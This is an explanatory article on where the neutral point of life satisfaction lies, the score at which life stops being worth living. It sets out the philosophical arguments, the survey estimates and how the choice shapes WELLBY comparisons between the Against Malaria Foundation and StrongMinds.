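# The neutral point of life satisfaction: where on a 0–10 scale life becomes worth living

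## What the neutral point is, and the arguments for 0, for 5 and for a point between

The neutral point of life satisfaction is the score, on a scale from 0 to 10, at which going on living is neither better nor worse for a person than not existing. Living longer is good for people above that score and bad for people below it. Economists, charity evaluators and some governments now measure the benefits of policies in points of life satisfaction, and anyone comparing a policy that improves lives with one that lengthens them has to choose a neutral point. Nobody has established where it lies. Researchers have used 0, 5 and several numbers in between, and average answers in small public surveys range from about 0.6 to about 6.

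### The two survey questions

Life satisfaction scores come from a single question. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) recommends this wording for official surveys in its *Core and extended survey modules* (2025): "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?" People answer with a number from 0 ("not at all satisfied") to 10 ("completely satisfied"). The country rankings in the World Happiness Report use a similar question, the Cantril ladder. Respondents imagine a ladder numbered from 0 at the bottom, "the worst possible life for you", to 10 at the top, "the best possible life for you". The interviewer then asks on which step "would you say you personally feel you stand at this time?"

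Neither question marks the point where life becomes worth living. Only the ends of the scale are labelled, and the wording doesn't compare any step with not existing. People also differ over what the ends mean. Samuelsson, Dupret and colleagues (2023), in *Can we trust wellbeing surveys?*, asked 128 people in the UK what a 0 for life satisfaction meant to them. About 48% chose the least satisfied that any human could possibly be, and 34% the least satisfied that they themselves could become. The OECD classes scores of 4 or below as "low life satisfaction", but this threshold is for reporting statistics. It also recommends a question about how "worthwhile" people find the things they do, and warns translators not to turn it into a question about whether life is worth living.

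The end labels vary between surveys, which affects whether 5 is a midpoint between dissatisfaction and satisfaction. Interviewers for the Gallup World Poll have described 0 as "dissatisfied" and 10 as "satisfied", so 5 is a natural answer for someone who is neither. On the OECD's labels, 0 means no satisfaction, so 5 could just as well mean "half satisfied".

Answers to the life satisfaction question and the ladder can differ too. *Are international happiness rankings reliable?* (2025) compares three large international surveys. In one of them, the Global Flourishing Study, the same people in 22 countries answered both questions, and the two country rankings correlate at only about 0.6. Egypt ranks near the top on life satisfaction and near the bottom on the ladder. In the Gallup World Poll, the correlation is 0.92. But African countries averaged 1.8 points higher on life satisfaction in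 the World Values Survey than in the Gallup poll, on nearly the same question. A neutral point found with one question in one survey may therefore not apply to another question or survey.

### Definitions

Samuelsson and colleagues attach two conditions to the neutral point: the level of wellbeing is permanent, and only the effects on the person concerned count. A woman who answers 3 out of 10 may firmly want to go on living. If she wants to live because she expects to be at 6 next year, or because her children need her, her wish is poor evidence about the value to her of life at 3. But anyone proposing a neutral point has to address the case where she has thought about both conditions and would still choose to go on at 3 permanently, for her own sake alone.

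The zero point is the score at which a person is, on balance, neither satisfied nor dissatisfied. Much of the dispute over putting the neutral point at 5 is about whether the two points are the same score.

A WELLBY, or wellbeing-adjusted life year, is a gain of one point on a 0–10 wellbeing scale for one person for one year. The Centre for Economic Performance at the London School of Economics, where researchers developed the unit, reports that the UK Treasury has adopted it in the Green Book, its guide to appraising public spending. The Centre gives the current value of a WELLBY as £15,920 in 2024 prices. Raising someone from 6 to 7 for a year is worth one WELLBY wherever the neutral point lies, but the value of an extra year of life depends on the neutral point.

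Most researchers assume that scores are comparable (the same score stands for the same level of wellbeing in different people and at different times) and linear (each one-point step stands for the same change in wellbeing). These two assumptions together do not locate the neutral point. Plant (2020), in *A Happy Possibility About Happiness (And Other Subjective) Scales*, draws a parallel with temperature. Degrees Celsius are equal steps and mean the same to everyone, yet 0°C is not an absence of heat. A wellbeing scale could likewise meet both assumptions and have no true zero. Without comparability, however, a single neutral score for everybody would make little sense, because the same level of wellbeing might be a 2 for one person and a 4 for another.

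### The argument that leads to 5

The principled case for 5 starts from a view about death that philosophers call deprivationism. In steps, it runs:

1. Death is bad for a person because, and to the extent that, it deprives them of a good future. If their future would have been bad, death is good for them.
2. A future is good for a person if their wellbeing in it is positive on balance, and bad if it is negative.
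3. So a future of zero wellbeing is neutral.
4. Wellbeing consists in satisfaction with one's life.
5. A person who is neither satisfied nor dissatisfied answers 5.
6. So the neutral point is 5.

The premises about death and good futures place the neutral point at zero wellbeing, but they don't determine where that falls on a survey scale. The argument for 5 needs two further premises. The first is that wellbeing is life satisfaction, which makes the neutral point and the zero point coincide. The second is a claim about how people use the scale.

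Epicurus held, contrary to deprivationism, that death cannot be bad for the person who dies, since nothing is good or bad for someone who does not exist. Plant, McGuire and Dupret, in *The elephant in the bednet*, set out the puzzles that favour this view. Nobody experiences being dead, it is hard to name a time at which the dead are worse off, and nobody counts the ages before their birth as a harm. An Epicurean does not need a neutral point, because prolonging a life does not benefit the person at any score. Jeff McMahan's time-relative interest account is closer to deprivationism. On this account, people with only weak psychological ties to their later selves, such as infants, lose less by dying, so some deaths are less bad than deprivationists suppose. But weak ties only reduce the loss and cannot turn a good future into a bad one, so the account does not move the neutral point.

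Thomas Nagel denied that a life needs positive wellbeing to be worth living, though the claim looks close to a truism. He held that experience itself is "emphatically positive", so a life can be worth living even when the bad in it outweighs the good. The neutral point would then lie somewhere below zero wellbeing, and the woman at 3 could be badly off and still right to want more life. Lee argues against this in *The Neutrality of Life* by considering how much value life itself could add. If it adds a fixed amount every year, an endless life of empty experience, without pleasure, knowledge or friendship, is better than an excellent life of normal length. If it instead adds one fixed amount regardless of length, that amount must be big enough to offset some seventy years of mildly bad life. A one-minute life would then also be worth living, even if it held nothing but suffering more than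 38 million times as intense. Lee argues that intermediate versions have similar problems.

The endless grey life is the more important of Lee's cases for the neutral point, because only a bonus that grows with time could lower that point. Anyone already alive has the one-off bonus, and another year adds nothing to it, so the neutral point for continuing to live would stay at zero wellbeing. A defender of Nagel might say that the bonus grows for a while and then levels off, but the neutral point would then be lower for the young than for the old, which is odd.

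There is decent evidence that 5 means neither satisfied nor dissatisfied on a scale that runs from "extremely dissatisfied" to "extremely satisfied". About 70% of respondents in Samuelsson and colleagues' study, which used this scale, put an even balance of satisfaction and dissatisfaction at exactly 5, though some may have picked it because it looked like the expected answer. It is less clear whether people would do the same on the OECD's scale, which starts at "not at all satisfied".

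The premise that wellbeing consists in life satisfaction is the most open to challenge, and one reason to doubt it is the conclusion it helps to produce.

### Against 5 and against 0

Many people score below 5. In 2022, Plant and colleagues gave the example of Rwanda, where average life satisfaction was around 3. If 5 is neutral, the average Rwandan has a bad life, and a doctor who extends that life without improving it harms the patient. Someone who reports 3 would be wrong to want more years at that level, because each would be two points below neutral.

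Plant and colleagues list several ways to resist this conclusion. The neutral point may be lower than 5. Life satisfaction may be the wrong measure of wellbeing, and they note that 90% of Rwandans described themselves as happy or very happy. Or wellbeing in Rwanda may rise, so that saving an average life there is good in expectation even if the present level is bad. This last reply is compatible with a neutral point of 5, but it doesn't apply to the woman, because her score of 3 is assumed to be permanent.

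A supporter of 5 can also accept the result and try to soften it by arguing that improving her life would still be good, and that others might have a duty to save her even if living longer were bad for her. But it is still hard to explain why she, and presumably many others at her level, should be so mistaken about their own lives. There is a reason for caution from health economics. Quality-adjusted life years, a standard measure of health benefits, are based on trade-offs that members of the public make between imaginary states of health, and some conditions are rated worse than death. Plant and colleagues cite work by Bernfort and colleagues (2018) on elderly Swedes with such conditions, 45% of whom said they were happy or fairly happy. The other 55% said they were not, so the line between better and worse than death had some meaning, but it was in the wrong place for many people.

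If the neutral point is 0, which Richard Layard and colleagues used in 2020, the woman at 3 is right to want to live, but so is everybody else. The scale has no negative scores, so even a life of constant agony would count as neutral at worst. Most people seem to think that a life can be worse than that. In a survey also cited by Plant and colleagues, 67% of 667 Irish respondents disagreed with the statement that they would want doctors to keep them alive at all costs if they were severely ill with no hope of recovery. Refusing treatment near the end of life is different from judging that years of life would be bad, but part of the case for assisted dying is that death can sometimes be better for a person than continuing to live.

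The main appeal of setting the neutral point at 0 is that it avoids giving too little weight to saving lives. But giving too much weight is also a mistake, because the money could have gone to improving lives instead. Someone might still defend 0 as a convenient approximation because lives of unbroken misery are rare. The actual neutral point would then be slightly above 0, and they would still need to specify where.

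### A number in between

A neutral point of 2 implies that the woman's life is worth continuing and a life of agony at 0 is not, but so does any other number above 0 and below 3. Her case sets a ceiling on her own neutral point without showing how far below that ceiling it lies. In *Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes*, a paper for the Happier Lives Institute, a research organisation that compares charities by their effects on wellbeing, Dupret and Plant (2026) call any particular choice between 0 and 5 arguably ad hoc. The choice of 5 at least rests on a principle, that death is neutral where wellbeing is zero, while the choice of 2 rests only on the wish not to go too far in either direction.

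A neutral point between 0 and 5 also makes the scale lopsided. If the neutral point is 2 and the steps are equal, the best life on the scale is eight points above neutral and the worst is only two below. Plant and colleagues observe that this conflicts with a common intuition that the worst possible lives are worse than the best are good. If that intuition is right, the neutral point would be above 5. They also mention an argument for 10, on which any dissatisfaction makes a life negative.

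There are two ways to defend 2 against this. One is to drop linearity and suppose that the steps near the bottom of the scale are larger than those near the top, so that two points of badness can outweigh eight of goodness. But WELLBYs depend on equal steps, so this defence would undermine them. The other defence keeps the steps equal and draws on Plant's proposal, in the 2020 paper, that people take the ends of a scale to be the highest and lowest levels that occur in practice. The worst possible life may then be much worse than anything on the scale. If actual lives lie mostly on the good side, a scale that covers only those lives would have more points above the neutral point than below it.

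### What wellbeing consists in

Hedonists hold that wellbeing consists in happiness, meaning a balance of pleasant over unpleasant experience. On their view, a future is worth having if the person would be happy in it on average, so the neutral point is 5 on a happiness scale where 5 means neither happy nor unhappy. On the life satisfaction scale, it is whatever score people report when their pleasant and unpleasant experiences balance. That score could be well under 5, since a person can be cheerful from day to day and still judge that life has fallen short. The woman at 3 might be like that. But if she is miserable most of the time, a hedonist has to say that more life at that level would be bad for her, whatever she wants.

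Life satisfaction theorists, of whom the philosopher L. W. Sumner is probably the leading one, hold that wellbeing consists in a person's own overall judgement of how their life is going. This view is appealing because it makes each person the authority on their own case. Dupret and Plant point out that if people decide what makes their lives go well, they might also decide their own neutral point, the score at which life would stop being worth continuing. If so, the woman's own judgement puts her neutral point below 3. Somebody else's may be 4, and there need be no single number for everyone.

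Yet she is also dissatisfied on balance. If her wellbeing is her judgement of her life, it looks negative, and on the deprivationist argument living longer should be bad for her. Samuelsson and colleagues think a person could coherently be dissatisfied with their life without preferring not to exist. Daniel Haybron, a critic of the theory, gives a reason the two judgements might differ. He argues that satisfaction measures whether a life is good enough rather than how good it is. A woman with high standards could find that her life falls well short of them and is still well worth having. If so, the point where satisfaction turns into dissatisfaction is not the point where wellbeing becomes negative, and the argument for 5 fails.

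Dupret and Plant suggest another way to reconcile the reasoning behind 5 with the answers near 2 that several surveys have produced. People may expect to be neutral in happiness when their life satisfaction is 2 out of 10. If wellbeing is happiness, their neutral point would then be at zero wellbeing, which corresponds to 2 on the satisfaction scale. The Rwandan figures, which show low satisfaction but widespread reports of happiness, fit this well enough, though it is still a conjecture. Testing it would mean measuring happiness and satisfaction in the same people, finding the satisfaction score at which happiness and unhappiness balance, and checking whether respondents have that balance in mind when they answer. The score might also differ from country to country.

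Plant (2025), in *Can I get a little less life satisfaction, please?*, rejects the life satisfaction theory. One objection is whimsicality. Suppose a man decides one day that all that matters is having studied some philosophy, which he has done, and the next day that all that matters is being King of England, which he is not. According to the theory, his wellbeing falls from the maximum to the minimum overnight, though only his opinion has changed. Plant argues that a theory of wellbeing must hold in principle, even if real people are steadier than this, as defenders may reply. He adds that if the theory were true, people ought to be whimsical, since they could reach a perfect life by changing their minds. Sumner requires the judgement to be informed and free of manipulation, but a well-informed person can still change what matters to them at will. If the judgement must also be sincere, a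 gay man who cannot shake off a childhood belief that homosexuality is wrong would count as badly off because of a belief he wishes he did not have.

Whimsicality is, if anything, a bigger problem for a neutral point that people set for themselves. If the woman at 3 moved her neutral point from 2 to 4 in an afternoon, saving her life would change from a benefit to a harm, even though her health, company and mood had stayed the same.

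Plant's other objection is that the theory covers too few beings. Infants, most animals and some people with cognitive disabilities cannot judge their lives as a whole, so on the theory nothing is good or bad for them, and setting fire to a dog would not make the dog worse off. One reply is to use the judgement the dog would make if it could, but Plant argues that a creature able to make that judgement would no longer be the same dog. Another reply is to count happiness as well as satisfaction, but then something is good for people whether or not they judge it to be, which removes the motivation for the theory. Infants matter a good deal to decisions about saving lives. Plant and colleagues report that 58% of those who die of malaria are under five. A defender can point to the judgements a surviving child will make as an adult, which would at least give the later years a score, though the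 infant would still have no neutral point of its own.

Plant accepts that life satisfaction scores can be good indicators of wellbeing even if they are not what wellbeing is. On a life satisfaction theory, the woman's firm preference for going on at 3 nearly settles where her neutral point is. But if wellbeing is happiness, her preference is only evidence, and a record of how she feels from day to day could outweigh it.

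## What people say when asked where life stops being worth living

Few researchers have asked people directly where they would put the neutral point, and most of those few did not publish their results. The best documented attempt is the pilot by Samuelsson and colleagues, which the Happier Lives Institute ran to prepare for a larger survey.

### The 2023 pilot

All 128 respondents gave the score they would choose if they were "just as satisfied as [they] were dissatisfied" with life overall. This question was meant to locate the zero point, and the average answer was 5.3. Only 79 of them answered an open question about the neutral point, "At what level of life satisfaction would your life cease being worth living", disregarding any effects on other people. Their average answer was 1.26.

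The second number of respondents is smaller because the researchers tried two versions of the question. They first randomly assigned 51 people to the open version and 49 to a yes/no version, which asked whether a life at a particular score between 0 and 5 "for the rest of your life" would be worth living. That left roughly eight answers for each score, too few to be informative, so the researchers dropped the yes/no version and gave the next 28 people only the open one. A drawback of this choice is that the open version didn't tell people the score would be permanent.

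The average of 1.26 is a poor summary of the answers because a few high ones pulled it up. Of the 79 people, 38 chose 0 and 17 chose 1. The average excludes those who ticked "Other", and the percentages that Samuelsson and colleagues report imply that 73 people gave a number. If so, the median answer was 0, and 60 of the 73 answers were 2 or lower. The other 13 must have averaged about 5, and without them the average would have been about 0.45. Those 13 people may have had stricter standards for a life worth living, or some of them may have confused the neutral point with the zero point. Confusion is plausible because an earlier trial with 24 people had produced many very high answers. The researchers called those answers nonsensical and simplified the survey in response. The median respondent spent 12.5 seconds on the open question.

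Answers of 0 are also ambiguous. A person who thinks life stops being worth living at exactly 0 would choose 0, but so might a person who thinks life is worth living at every score, since the scale goes no lower.

Samuelsson and colleagues doubt that 1.3 is a valid estimate of the neutral point. Respondents may have counted effects on others despite being told not to, or imagined a bad period rather than a permanent state. They may also have felt they ought to affirm the value of life, and so been unwilling to say a life wasn't worth living unless it was truly miserable. Each of these would usually lower the answer, so the neutral point as defined could be higher than 1.3.

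A larger American survey gives some support to the first two doubts. In *What Do Happiness Data Mean?*, Benjamin, Debnam Guzman and colleagues (2021) asked about 3,000 people a wellbeing question, then asked whom and what periods they had considered when answering. Respondents gave most weight to themselves and the present, but also some to their families, wider circles, the past and the future. A mother's score of 2 may therefore already reflect how her children are doing and what she expects next year. To imagine a permanent 2 for her own sake alone, she has to leave out things she normally includes. Respondents focused more on themselves when answering the ladder question than the life satisfaction question, so the ladder may suit this purpose better.

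### Other surveys

Dupret and Plant list the pilot's two results alongside six from other researchers. Tessa Peasgood and colleagues surveyed people in the UK, and the research organisation IDinsight surveyed people in Ghana and Kenya. Rethink Priorities, a think tank, ran two small surveys, and Julian Jamison and colleagues ran a much larger one in three countries. Dupret and Plant convert all the answers to a 0–10 scale.

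| Survey | What respondents judged | Sample | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samuelsson and colleagues | Level at which their own life stops being worth living | 79, UK | 1.26 |
| Samuelsson and colleagues | Level at which satisfaction and dissatisfaction balance | 128, UK | 5.30 |
| Peasgood and colleagues | Trade-offs between length and quality of life | 75, UK | 2.00 |
| IDinsight | Point on a ladder that is worse than dying | 70, Ghana and Kenya | 0.56 |
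| Rethink Priorities | Level at which they would rather be alive than dead | 35, probably UK | 2.49 |
| Rethink Priorities | Minimally acceptable level for living an extra year | 101, probably UK | 6.05 |
| Jamison and colleagues | Policies that save people from dying | 1,800, Brazil, China and UK | 2.39 |
| Jamison and colleagues | Policies that save people from non-existence | 1,800, Brazil, China and UK | 2.54 |

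Peasgood and colleagues' estimate of 2 has been the most influential, because the UK Treasury's wellbeing guidance cites it. They used time trade-offs, a method from health economics in which respondents compare a longer life in a poor state with a shorter life in a good one. If ten years at some score seem no better to them than dying at once, that score is their neutral point. One advantage over the pilot's open question is that respondents are told how long the poor state lasts. But Dupret and Plant advise against relying on the result, because the paper is not publicly available, the sample was small, and a method designed for health may not be the most direct way to ask about wellbeing.

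IDinsight's average of 0.56 is the lowest. If people answered in whole steps, at least 44% must have said 0. Poor people in Ghana and Kenya may want to go on living at levels of life satisfaction where British respondents would not, or people may be less willing to call a life "worse than dying" than "not worth living". IDinsight's survey and the pilot differ in country, wording and type of scale, so we can't tell these explanations apart by comparing the two surveys.

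The two Rethink Priorities surveys show more clearly how much wording matters. People asked at what level they would rather be alive than dead averaged about 2.5, while people asked what level would be minimally acceptable for an extra year of life averaged about 6. The groups were small and contained different people, but a gap of 3.5 points is probably too big to be chance. A person can find a year of life unacceptable and still prefer it to being dead, much as the woman at 3 could be dissatisfied with her life and want to go on. The survey with the lower average used a scale that ran from the worst pain, suffering and unhappiness to the best pleasure, positive experience and happiness. The bottom of that scale sounds much worse than being "not at all satisfied" with life, so a 2.5 on it may not correspond to a life satisfaction score of 2.5.

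Jamison and colleagues had by far the largest sample, but in September 2026 Dupret and Plant still described the survey as unpublished. Respondents compared policies, so they were judging other people's lives, and perhaps their own too. This may reduce the influence of their own fear of death, but their answers could also reflect a reluctance to let others die. Replacing "dying" with "non-existence" raised the average by only 0.15, which suggests that distress about the process of dying was not the main influence on the answers. This scale, too, mixed several definitions of wellbeing.

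### The average of 2.82

Dupret and Plant calculate an average of 2.82 across the eight results, or 2.58 when weighted by sample size. Both averages combine answers to different questions. The pilot's 5.30 estimates the zero point, so it belongs in the average only if the zero point and the neutral point are the same, which is disputed. The 6.05 measures what people find acceptable.

Dupret and Plant do not report the average without these two results, but it can be calculated from their table. The simple average of the remaining six is about 1.9, and the weighted average is about 2.4. The weighted average hardly changes because it depends almost entirely on one survey, by Jamison and colleagues. That survey supplies two of the eight results, each with a sample of 1,800, and together they carry 88% of the weight in the original average and 93% after the exclusions. If they are also excluded,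 the weighted average of the remaining four is about 1.5.

Weighting by sample size makes sense when surveys measure the same thing and differ mainly in random error, but most of the variation here comes from differences in the questions. A sample of 1,800 gives a precise answer to a question about policies, but that doesn't make the question better than the one IDinsight asked 70 people. Dupret and Plant recommend that analysts show how their results change with different neutral points, which seems a better use of the table than averaging its values.

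### Gambles with death

People may reveal more by choosing between options than by naming a number. For *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025) described five imaginary people to 300 UK adults. They ranged from A, who loves everything about life, to E, who is physically unable to work, struggles to pay the bills and is always lonely. Respondents' median guesses of life satisfaction for A to E were 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2.

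Respondents then decided whether to accept medical gambles. In one, they could stay in E's situation or accept a treatment that would either move them up to D's situation or kill them. The risk of death started at 1 in 2 and fell in steps, to 1 in 5, 1 in 10 and eventually 1 in a million, until the respondent accepted.

If a person is indifferent when the risk of death is *p*, then on the standard theory of choice under risk:

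value of E = *p* × value of death + (1 − *p*) × value of D

The loss from E to death is therefore (1 − *p*)/*p* times as large as the gain from E to D. The median ratio was 2.2, which corresponds to a risk of about 31%. If value rises in equal steps with the score, moving from E to D gains 2 points and dying at E loses 2.2 × 2 = 4.4 points. That would put death at 2 − 4.4 = −2.4, well below the bottom of the scale.

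The calculation is imprecise because it assigns a ratio of 2.2 to everyone who refused a risk of 1 in 2 but accepted 1 in 5. Their true ratio could be anywhere between 1 and 4, which would put the neutral point anywhere between 0 and −6.

Risk aversion is a more serious problem. Cooper and colleagues also offered gambles without death, such as staying at D with a score of 4 or taking a chance of moving up to 6 or down to 2. If each point were worth the same, a person should be indifferent at even odds, a ratio of 1. The median ratio was again 2.2, so people wanted much better than even odds before they would risk losing two points to gain two. The result for death may therefore show only that they treat dying at 2 like another fall of two points. On this reading, the median respondent's neutral point is about 0, though this estimate is also rough because the risks varied in wide steps.

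People could be risk-averse in this way and still use the scale evenly. Cooper and colleagues point out that someone might regard each step as the same amount of satisfaction but care more about avoiding a fall from 4 to 2 than about rising from 4 to 6.

The method also can't record that a life is worse than death, because death is always the losing outcome and the analysis places it below all five lives. A respondent who thinks E's life is worse than death can only accept the first risk offered, which the analysis records as a ratio of about 0.4. On the equal-steps reading, this puts the neutral point at about 1.2, the highest result the method can give for someone who scores E at 2 and D at 4. At least a quarter of respondents gave this answer. Some of them may have had neutral points of 2 or more, but we can't tell from the data.

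Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with a neutral point of 2 for most people. Someone at 2 whose neutral point is 2 loses nothing by dying, so they should accept any risk of death for a chance of reaching 4. About two thirds of respondents would not accept even odds. Cooper and colleagues note the conflict with Peasgood's result and call for more research on choices between low scores and death.

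Respondents were much more cautious when they chose as a policymaker for a whole population that included themselves. For the same gamble between E, D and death, the median ratio rose to 30.6, and some people refused even a 1 in a million risk of death. With equal steps, a ratio of 30.6 would put death at about −59, which is implausible as a neutral point. Many people were probably following a rule against policies that kill, and similar rules could have influenced the policy choices in Jamison's survey.

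### Whether the answers can be averaged

*A Happy Probability* (2024), an Oxford working paper, explains that scores can be averaged like heights or weights only if they are comparable and linear. The same applies to neutral points. Suppose Peter and Anna agree about what kind of life is only just worth living, but Peter tends to use higher numbers, so he scores that life at 3 and she scores it at 1. If each of them reports a life satisfaction of 2, Peter is below neutral and Anna is above it, but a calculation based on their average neutral point of 2 treats both as exactly neutral. Comparing each person's score with their own neutral point would avoid this error, provided they use the scale the same way when they rate their life and when they place the neutral point.

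There is good evidence that people use scales differently. The Unjournal's *Workshop Summary* (2026) describes the economist Daniel Benjamin's presentation of a survey of about 10,000 Americans. Respondents rated their own lives, short stories about other lives, and the darkness of circles on a screen. People who rated the same stories higher also tended to rate their own lives higher, which suggests that differences in reported life satisfaction come partly from how people use numbers. Correcting for this raised the estimated benefit of income by more than half and the estimated harm of unemployment by about a quarter. The 2023 pilot by Samuelsson and colleagues included similar stories but had too few respondents to estimate how comparable the answers were.

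The evidence on linearity is more reassuring. In the pilot, 56% of respondents said they treated the steps as equal. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, found in experiments that most departures from equal steps were small. They also re-ran the analyses in 73 published papers on wellbeing and found that even modest departures could considerably change the relative size of effects, such as how much income would make up for being unemployed. The choice between longer and better lives also depends on relative sizes, so modest departures could affect it too.

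Unequal steps on the scale can distort an average. Suppose half of a group puts the neutral point at 0 and the other half at 4, for an average of 2. If the step from 0 to 1 is twice as large as each of the others, the level of wellbeing halfway between the two answers is at 1.5 on the scale. The median is safer because stretching the steps does not change the order of the answers. In the pilot the median was 0, so using it instead of the average would change the result more than most plausible corrections for unequal steps. But the median doesn't help with Peter and Anna, who mean different things by their numbers.

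### Whether public opinion should decide

Better surveys could fix some of these problems, but they would still only show what people think. Samuelsson and colleagues accept that survey answers cannot settle when a life is worth living, and that how much weight the answers deserve depends on one's moral theory. They contrast a "theory-led" approach, which starts by deciding what wellbeing is, with a "data-led" one, which tries to avoid taking sides on that question. The results so far count against the data-led approach. Researchers have to choose between "worth living", "worse than dying" and "minimally acceptable", and the averages for these phrases range from 0.56 to 6.05. It is hard to see how they could choose without a view about what the neutral point is meant to be.

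A hedonist has little reason to defer to the public, because how people with low scores feel day to day is better evidence than what other people think of their lives.

Public opinion matters more under the life satisfaction theory, but that theory gives people authority only over their own lives, and using an average overrides it. Nearly half of the people who answered the pilot's open question put their neutral point at 0. If a government sets the neutral point at 2, it will treat a year at a score of 1 as harmful to these people, even though their own answers put that year above neutral. A supporter of the theory should want to use each person's own neutral point, or at least those of the people whose lives are at stake.

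Most respondents are also judging lives they don't lead. In the pilot, nobody reported a life satisfaction of 0 or 1, so everyone who put their neutral point there was imagining such a life. Dupret pointed out at The Unjournal's workshop that standard health measures have the same weakness. WELLBYs are meant to avoid it by using people's reports about their own lives, but a neutral point taken from a general survey reintroduces it. For the lowest scores, that point determines whether a longer life counts as a benefit.

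There is still a democratic case for asking people, because governments need a number to compare longer lives with better ones, and one with public support may be more legitimate than one that a few researchers picked. This is a reasonable argument for consulting people about how to spend public money, but the spending rule they choose may not reflect where they think life stops being worth living. They might sensibly choose to count every extra year as a benefit, even if they believe that some lives are not worth living for the people who have them.

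## How the neutral point changes the choice between saving and improving lives

An extra year of life is worth the difference between the person's score in that year and the neutral point. To value a life saved, the Happier Lives Institute adds up these yearly differences and then adds the grief that other people avoid:

WELLBYs gained = Σ (Wₜ − N) × (1 − δ)ᵗ + G × R

Wₜ is the person's expected score in year t, and N is the neutral point. The discount rate δ gives less weight to distant, uncertain years. G is the grief that each friend or relative avoids, and R is the number of friends and relatives.

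If someone would live another 30 years at 7 out of 10, saving their life is worth (7 − 5) × 30 = 60 WELLBYs with a neutral point of 5, and (7 − 2) × 30 = 150 with a neutral point of 2. These figures ignore grief and discounting, which would shrink both in the same proportion. Raising the neutral point by one removes one WELLBY per year gained, so the choice of neutral point matters most when the people saved are young. With a neutral point of 4, saving someone who would live another 50 years at 3 counts as a loss of 50 WELLBYs.

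The neutral point, N, does not affect the value of a policy that changes only the quality of life. A person who goes from 6 to 8 for a year gains (8 − N) − (6 − N) = 2 WELLBYs, whatever N is. Samuelsson and colleagues compare two policies for 100 people who are all at 6. Raising them to 8 for one year yields 200 WELLBYs. Giving each of them an extra year at 6 yields 600 WELLBYs if the neutral point is 0, but only 100 if it is 5. The policies are equal when 100 × (6 − N) = 200, which gives a neutral point of 4. The extra year is the better policy if the neutral point is lower than that, and the worse one if it is higher. This break-even point depends on the size of the improvement, and would be 5 for a gain of one point and 3 for a gain of three.

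### Bednets and therapy

Plant and colleagues applied this reasoning to two charities in *The elephant in the bednet*. The Against Malaria Foundation (AMF) pays for bednets, which mainly save lives. StrongMinds treats depression among women in Africa through group therapy, usually held once or twice a week for four to eight weeks.

They assumed that the average person who dies of malaria is 20 and would otherwise have lived to 70, with an average life satisfaction of 4.95. Preventing one death cost $3,000. They added 2.4 WELLBYs per $1,000 for the grief AMF prevents and 4 for the higher incomes it leads to. On deprivationism, $1,000 given to AMF therefore produces (4.95 − N) × 50 ÷ 3 + 6.4 WELLBYs, where N is the neutral point. They estimated that StrongMinds produces 77 WELLBYs per $1,000 at every neutral point.

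| Neutral point | AMF, WELLBYs per $1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 89 |
| 0.5 | 81 |
| 1 | 72 |
| 2 | 56 |
| 3 | 39 |
| 4 | 22 |
| 5 | 6 |

With these inputs, the two charities are equally cost-effective at a neutral point of about 0.7. Plant and colleagues concluded that AMF was more cost-effective only for someone who accepted deprivationism and put the neutral point below 1. They found AMF to be at most 1.3 times as cost-effective as the other charity, a somewhat larger advantage than these rounded inputs produce.

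They also tried other views of how bad death is. One was the time-relative interest account, which gives less weight to the deaths of infants. In one version of it the value of saving a life peaks at age 5, and in another at 25. Both versions multiply the value of the years saved by a fraction. Even with a neutral point of 0, AMF needs about 86% of the full deprivationist value to match StrongMinds' 77 WELLBYs, so an average reduction of 15% puts StrongMinds ahead at every neutral point. More than half of those who die of malaria are under five, so the reduction could easily be that large.

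An Epicurean would count only the 6.4 WELLBYs from grief and income, which makes StrongMinds 12 times as cost-effective. Plant and colleagues thought more people might accept a weaker view, that death can be bad but living well matters more than living long.

The institute has since lowered its estimate for StrongMinds, partly because it had made an error about how much therapy benefits the rest of the household. It had read a study as showing better mental health among parents of treated children, when the study showed worse. Correcting this reduced the estimated benefit to each other household member from 53% of the recipient's benefit to 38%. In 2023 Joel McGuire, a researcher at the institute, gave a figure of 62 WELLBYs per $1,000. By November 2024 the institute's estimate was about 40, according to The Unjournal. If the inputs for AMF stay as they were in 2022, the break-even neutral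 point rises from 0.7 to 1.6 with the estimate of 62, and to 2.9 with the estimate of 40. Someone who put the neutral point at 2 would therefore have favoured StrongMinds in 2022 but would favour AMF on the 2024 figure.

### The dispute with GiveWell

GiveWell, a charity evaluator that recommends AMF, uses deprivationism and a neutral point of 0.5. Alex Cohen, a senior researcher there, estimated in 2023 that StrongMinds produces 17 WELLBYs per $1,000 and AMF about 70, which would make StrongMinds about a quarter as cost-effective as AMF. He thought the true figure could be anywhere from 5% to 80%.

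The two organisations nearly agreed about AMF, since the institute's inputs give about 80 at a neutral point of 0.5. They disagreed about therapy. Cohen expected a smaller effect outside trials, and reduced the trial results because participants may tell researchers what they want to hear and because journals favour positive findings. He also doubted that the benefits would last as long as the institute assumed, and estimated that each of the other household members benefits 15% as much as the recipient. He called these adjustments subjective. With StrongMinds at 17, the neutral point has to be a little above 4 for therapy to beat AMF, so on GiveWell's figures most of the dispute about neutral points does not affect the choice.

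Cohen also found it unintuitive that, on the institute's figures, giving therapy to 17 women is as good as preventing one death from malaria if the neutral point is 0.5. The number falls to about 11 women if the neutral point is 2, and to fewer than four if it is 4. Anyone who finds 17 too low has a reason to doubt the estimated benefit of therapy, a high neutral point, or both. Cohen acknowledged that such intuitions are limited evidence, because people may not know what would benefit them most.

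Other critics disputed the range of neutral points. One argued that nothing above 2 is defensible, partly because a neutral point of 5 implies that the average person in more than 40 countries would be better off dead. He also pointed to IDinsight's survey in Ghana and Kenya, whose respondents were more like the people GiveWell's charities help than the British respondents in other surveys were. The survey's average neutral point of 0.56 leaves out about a third of respondents, who said no life could be worse than death. Counting them as 0 lowers the average to 0.37.

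The institute's researchers replied that survey answers do not settle the matter. They had chosen the range from 0 to 5 to cover views that some reasonable people hold, and did not mean that every value in it was equally likely.

This is a fair defence of showing the whole range, but it does not support the institute's further claim that StrongMinds was better "under almost all assumptions". How many assumptions favour a charity depends on which ones are charted. With the 2022 estimates and deprivationism, AMF does better than StrongMinds across only about a seventh of a chart with neutral points from 0 to 5. The critic preferred a chart from 0.4 to 2. With the institute's later figure of 62 for StrongMinds, AMF does better across about three quarters of that range. He also wanted to leave out strict Epicureanism, which he thought nobody should act on. The institute replied that philosophers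 take the view seriously, but conceded that its earlier statement of confidence in StrongMinds had lacked nuance.

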